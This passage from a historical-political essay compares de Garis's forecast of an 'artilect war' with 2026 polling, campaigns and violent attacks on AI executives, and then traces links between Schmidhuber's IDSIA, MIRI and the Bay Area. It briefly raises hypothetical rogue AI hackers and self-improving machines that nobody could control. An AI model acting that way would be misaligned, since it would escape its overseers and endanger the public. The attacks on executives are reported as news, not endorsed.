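Polls from the fall of 2026 also show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The Associated Press and the research center NORC conducted one, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University conducted another after the White House and technology companies agreed on voluntary safety measures. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports its results in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support imposing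 independent safety standards on AI companies").

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, fall 2025 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Never 30%, only once it is safe 34%, in between 16%, yes 16% |
| Quinnipiac, in El Balad | What should happen to the development of powerful AI? | Pause 30%, slow down 47%, keep the same pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

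CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. These positions only partly follow party lines. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, but so did about half of Republicans.

Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which studies and polls on AI oversight, asked 1,007 likely voters about a ban on a local data center. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 57 percent supported the ban when the alternative was a data center with no special rules for AI, but only 38 percent did when the alternative came with safeguards. People who seem to be Terrans when given only two options may accept a compromise if offered one. All these polls are American, so they are weak evidence of how opinion would divide elsewhere.

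### Politics and violence so far

De Garis expected the subject to reach the public much sooner than it did. He bet in early 2001 that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years. More than a decade later, as Danaylov (2012) reports in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he thought it should be mainstream by 2014, partly because Hollywood was making films about it. The debate became mainstream roughly a decade after that, because of a kind of AI he had not predicted.

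The closest thing to a Terran manifesto with broad support is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. Soon afterward, the AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories.

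The statement leaves open whether anyone should ever build such machines. A Terran and a patient Cosmist could both sign it, even with opposite hopes about whether its conditions will ever be met. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, critics including Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objected that it did not explain how a ban would work. That is a serious gap, since Fearon's reasoning implies that a ban prevents conflict only if each side can check that the other is obeying it.

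In ordinary politics, other people have made the Terran argument about risk. Common Dreams quotes one supporter of a federal pause who thinks even a 5 percent chance of disaster is too high, whether from an AI-made bioweapon or a rogue AI hacker. He wants the federal government to stop the companies, and his proposal doesn't require anyone to attack them.

Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, raised more than $100 million in 2025 with support from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. De Garis expected the heads of AI companies to defend their life's work against the Terrans. He did not foresee that some of them would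 pay for campaigns to regulate AI, or that some would call for a slowdown, as the Los Angeles Times reports they have.

But de Garis did predict violence. In his 2001 draft, Terran groups sabotage companies and the leading researchers need bodyguards. On April 10, 2026, somebody threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) adds that the document described AI as a threat to humanity. This is close to a Terran motive. In June, police were still investigating whether he had help,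 according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

Other incidents fit the scenario less well. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, a man fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". People oppose data centers for many reasons, such as water use, and the note does not mention superhuman machines. On April 15, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". According to Ellis and colleagues, he said he needed to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Some executives now travel with armed guards, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Executives Are Hiring Security as Backlash Toward AI Gets Violent* (2026).

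These attacks came earlier than de Garis expected, since he thought violence would begin when machines were close to human intelligence in general, but they are still far from a war. Abrams, who studies extremism, considers opposition to AI a new worldview that can lead to violence on its own. But elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* ("The unchecked advance of AI fuels anti-technology extremism") notes that the great majority of opposition to AI is nonviolent and includes local campaigns against data centers and candidates who promise more oversight. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology, but no army followed him.

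### Camps or states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the dangerous conflicts over AI will be between states, which have armies, unlike the Terrans and Cosmists. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's project if it comes close to a superintelligence that would let the rival dominate other states. The government would start with cyberattacks and bomb data centers if necessary. This threat gives each government a reason not to race ahead. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

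A government's attack on a rival country's project would be a version of de Garis's first strike with a different attacker and a smaller target. A government can bomb a building, and it can stop a project without hunting down everyone who believes in it. But it might misjudge how close its rival is to succeeding, or start a larger war by attacking a nuclear power. The government also need not oppose building such machines, as de Garis's Terrans do. It might destroy the other country's machines because it wants to build its own first.

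De Garis expected the United States and China to compete over robot soldiers, and wrote that the ideological conflict he predicted could take on "strong overtones of international power politics". In his 2001 scenario, however, the competition ends when nearly all governments adopt the ban. That is the least convincing step in the scenario, because the governments that most fear a rival's machines are also likely to want their own.

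Public opinion could push governments the same way. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about their support for military uses of AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. This is only a correlation, and the questions were not about superhuman machines. Still, fear of AI does not always make people want less of it, perhaps because some fear facing an enemy who has more.

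In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent of respondents thought it important to keep competing with China over AI, but 81 percent put safety ahead of staying in the lead. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

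After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, Axios reported that month. The channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't solve Fearon's problem, because neither government has agreed to limits that the other could check.

So far, the division that could lead to a large war is more between states than between Cosmists and Terrans. A war between states could kill as many people as de Garis feared, but they would be fighting over who controls the machines. States might also compromise more easily than his Cosmists would. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons though both still wanted them, whereas a committed Cosmist would see any permanent limit on artilects as a tragedy.

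## How separate this work was from the Bay Area

Several of the best-known groups that warn about superhuman machines developed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a site where readers debate the same questions. If Schmidhuber and de Garis reached similar ideas without these groups, the agreement is better evidence for the ideas than if one side had copied the other.

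De Garis can't have copied them in 1989, when Yudkowsky was nine years old. But some Californians were already writing about very intelligent machines, including Eric Drexler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things molecule by molecule.

### The works they cited

The essay de Garis wrote in May 1989 lists fourteen works by other people, but not Drexler's. To show that specialists were starting to take artilects seriously, he cited Donald Michie, who had built up AI research in Edinburgh, and the American AI researcher David Waltz. For the hardware he relied on people such as Carver Mead, a chip designer at Caltech in Southern California. Two of the works came from Berkeley, but they were by Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers who thought AI researchers claimed too much.

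Good's name is also missing, although the essay's subtitle contains his phrase "ultra intelligent machine". De Garis may have picked it up from another book on his list, Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a popular British account of the computer revolution. It may also have reached him through Michie, who had worked with Good as a codebreaker during the Second World War. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist in San Diego, also built on Good in the 1993 essay that made the word "singularity" popular. De Garis and the Californians therefore probably drew on the same British source, which makes their agreement less impressive than if they had reached it independently. De Garis added the prediction of a war over AI. In 2001 he claimed to be the only person predicting one, though by then he was also using the word "singularity".

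The 2006 version of the Gödel machine paper has 63 references, and Schmidhuber is the first author of 22 of them. He cites Gödel, Levin, Solomonoff and Hutter, but not Good or Vinge. The nearest thing to a Bay Area predecessor is Douglas Lenat, who worked at Stanford in the early 1980s on a program that changed its own rules with human help. Schmidhuber wrote that there had been "little work in this vein outside our own labs".

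A missing citation doesn't prove that Schmidhuber hadn't read Good, because Good's essay contains no theorem that a mathematical paper would need to cite. The dates are better evidence that he worked separately. His thesis on learning how to learn is from 1987, and his group was running self-modifying programs years before the Singularity Institute existed. He later said in his Serious Science lecture that his machines formalize Good's ideas, but he was describing how the two fit together, not where he got the design.

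The two men did not cite each other in these works either. Both worked in Europe in the late 1980s, but they did not belong to a common school like the one in California.

### De Garis's early readers in California

De Garis looked for American readers from the start. He wrote his first article on artilects in Brussels, and it appeared in *AI Magazine*, according to his abstract page. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional society with its office in Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley, published the magazine, and its members were the article's first readers.

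In 1997 the San Francisco magazine *Wired* interviewed de Garis. Hal Finney, a programmer, summarized it in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) for the extropian mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from aging and other limits. Many of them lived in California, though the institute behind the list was near Los Angeles, not in the Bay Area. Finney compared de Garis with Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher in Pittsburgh. Moravec had suggested that machines in space would leave Earth alone for a while, whereas de Garis expected a war.

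Eight years after the first article, Finney still had to explain who the Cosmists and Terrans were, but he treated machines leaving Earth as a familiar idea. The extropians already had their own version of the future, and de Garis's was more violent. Finney was not alarmed, noting that de Garis was still working on a "milli-brain" of a million neurons and had "a ways to go before his machines take over". This one post shows that people on the list knew about de Garis, but it doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind.

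De Garis depended on Silicon Valley more directly for hardware. The CAM-Brain Machine used rewirable chips from Xilinx, a company in San Jose. He had learned about such chips in 1992 from an engineer at George Mason University in Virginia. When Xilinx stopped selling the chips, Korkin had to fight to get the remaining ones, which delayed the project by many months.

### Goertzel and the Singularity Summit

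Ben Goertzel connects nearly everyone discussed here. Schmidhuber thanked him for comments on the Gödel machine and wrote two chapters for *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. Yudkowsky has a chapter in the same book. According to Danaylov, Goertzel also edited a journal issue with de Garis. He helped organize the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in 2008, where de Garis presented his paper on the artilect war.

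By 2009 Goertzel was director of research at the Singularity Institute, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*. But he was not a follower of Yudkowsky, and in 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "scary idea", that advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless somebody proved it safe first.

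Schmidhuber did speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute had held its earlier summits in the Bay Area, but this one took place in New York on October 3 and 4. A press release from the Singularity Institute (2009) announced that he would discuss "the mathematical essence of beauty and creativity". According to a live report in The New Atlantis (2009), he told jokes and then applied his theory of curiosity to music, art and science. He did not present the Gödel machine in the talk.

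The reporter found the theory thought-provoking but thought it took the metaphor of compression too far, objecting that people enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting for the painting itself, not for any simple equation behind it. A blogger for Discover called the talk "probably my favorite presentation" but had already encountered the ideas. The invitation shows that the institute knew and valued Schmidhuber's work, but not that the audience connected him with self-improving machines.

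Schmidhuber stayed in contact with people in the Bay Area. He updated his essay on the convergence of history for *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection that also has chapters by members of the institute (Schmidhuber, 2012).

### Löb's theorem goes back to Lugano

The closest exchange of ideas concerned the Löbian obstacle. Researchers at MIRI, by then in Berkeley, studied the obstacle in designs similar to the Gödel machine, and in 2013 MIRI interviewed Steunebrink about his attempt to build a Gödel machine. Two years later, the obstacle appeared in a proposal from Schmidhuber's laboratory.

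A LessWrong post, *Anyone know more about this proposal from IDSIA?*, quotes the proposal's abstract. The proposal lists three drawbacks of using formal proof to keep a self-improving system benevolent: its idealized assumptions, the Löbian obstacle, and the difficulty of finding provably beneficial changes. It then turns to what it calls experience-based AI.

These are serious objections to the Gödel machine, and they came from the institute where Schmidhuber had designed it. By 2015 researchers in Lugano and Berkeley were working on the same problem. But they don't seem to have been one close community, since at least one LessWrong reader had to ask strangers, in the post's title, what the people at IDSIA were doing.

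The project also differed from Schmidhuber in its aim. He had thought attempts to ensure provably friendly AIs seemed doomed, while Steunebrink's project summary describes a "pressing need" to keep machines benevolent as they come to surpass people. Steunebrink did not promise proofs, so the two views don't strictly contradict each other, but his concern was much closer to MIRI's than to Schmidhuber's optimism about robots in space.

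### Gers, Legg and Hutter

Felix Gers is the clearest personal link between Schmidhuber and de Garis. De Garis recalled that Gers listened to his list of requirements for a simpler network model and came back two weeks later with one, called CoDi. Gers then took a doctorate at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, in cooperation with IDSIA, according to his BHT Berlin staff profile, *Felix Gers*. The university's record of the thesis, Gers (2001), *Long short-term memory in recurrent neural networks*, lists Wulfram Gerstner with him. Gerstner was formally the supervisor, and Schmidhuber was one of the examiners.

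Gers worked in both places. In another Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber counts him among the "brilliant students in my lab" and credits him with the forget gate, which lets a long short-term memory network clear information it no longer needs. *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber, 2002) showed that an improved version could learn to distinguish signals spaced 50 steps apart from those spaced 49 apart. This work trains networks by gradient descent instead of evolving them. Gers took his skill with neural networks from Kyoto to Switzerland, but nothing in these papers suggests that he also took de Garis's method or politics.

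Shane Legg had closer ties to the Bay Area. Legg, a New Zealander, worked for Goertzel's company in New York before taking a doctorate at IDSIA under Hutter, and Schmidhuber thanked him, among others, in 2006. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis and Legg met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Thiel was also a major donor to the Singularity Institute. Google, whose headquarters are in Silicon Valley, bought DeepMind in 2014.

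Hutter left IDSIA for the Australian National University in 2006, and in 2019 he joined DeepMind too. Two more of the students Schmidhuber names in his lecture, Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, had joined it much earlier.

IDSIA's strongest connection to the Bay Area was through its students, and most of the influence went outward from Lugano. Californian investors funded people trained at the Swiss institute. Those people went to London, but not to build a Gödel machine. DeepMind became famous for neural networks that learn by trial and error, which owe more to other work at IDSIA than to the Gödel machine.

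### Who paid

The early money came from governments and companies far from California. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for Hutter's work on optimal search and AIXI through a grant to Schmidhuber. ATR, the Kyoto laboratory, paid for the CAM-Brain Machine. In 2000 the Brussels government gave de Garis a million dollars to build an artificial brain that would control a small robot with hundreds of behaviors. By early 2001 two of the four CAM-Brain Machines were in Belgium, and de Garis called the country "in a sense" the world leader in his field.

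In 2015, the Future of Life Institute in Boston recommended a grant of $196,650 for Steunebrink's project, according to *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016). The money for the whole round came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then based in San Francisco, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). They provided about $7 million for 37 teams, an average of roughly $189,000, so IDSIA's grant was typical in size. It came twelve years after the first Gödel machine paper, so it cannot have shaped the design.

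### How people received the two men

Schmidhuber had a successful scientific career. World Science Festival's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* credits him with more than 200 peer-reviewed papers, and his laboratory with winning several contests in handwriting recognition and computer vision. Other researchers looked for gaps in the Gödel machine's logic, tried to build it, and named new systems after it. But most of his reputation comes from neural networks that work, and that reputation lends little support to his forecast that superior machines will leave people in peace.

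De Garis reached the public mainly through journalists. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European media for what he called "masculism", which held that women should earn their own living instead of depending on their husbands. By his count he appeared more than 150 times in half a dozen countries. He wrote that this had taught him how to promote a new ideology, which he later did with Cosmism. Around 2000 the language site World Wide Words discussed the word "artilect" and said he had apparently coined it. In February 2001, while still at Starlab in Brussels, he published an essay on Kurzweil's website. He had more trouble with book publishers. An American literary agent told him that an earlier draft of *The Artilect War* was "quite well written" but "fantastical".

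Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis*, written while de Garis was at Starlab, began with a colleague asking whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel answered that he certainly wasn't. He admired the CAM-Brain Machine but thought it was seriously limited because an engineer had to specify exactly which outputs a network should give for which inputs, which is hard to do for a skill such as dealing with other minds. He found de Garis's political predictions "much less convincing" and thought any future world war would be about religion, money and national pride.

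Goertzel also compared de Garis with Bill Joy, chief scientist of the Silicon Valley company Sun Microsystems, who had recently warned about AI and other new technologies. Joy kept working in computing but not on the machines he feared, whereas de Garis was building artificial brains while warning that they might destroy the world. By then the Bay Area had its own well-known alarmists, who could make the case without building what they feared or predicting billions of deaths.

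De Garis's forecast of war did not lead to a line of research comparable to the one that followed Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. MIRI's researchers shared de Garis's fear of machines that nobody could control, but they studied the machines' goals and reasoning, and for that work Schmidhuber had given them a precise design to examine. Political scientists who study how AI could lead to war mostly start from rivalry between states.

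The case for independence is strongest for the origin of the ideas, though de Garis probably owed something to Good. The funding also stayed separate for most of the period, but the audience did not, because de Garis was addressing American AI researchers from 1989 and Schmidhuber had joined Goertzel's circle by the mid-2000s. When the two men and the Californians agree after that, each side could have learned from the other.
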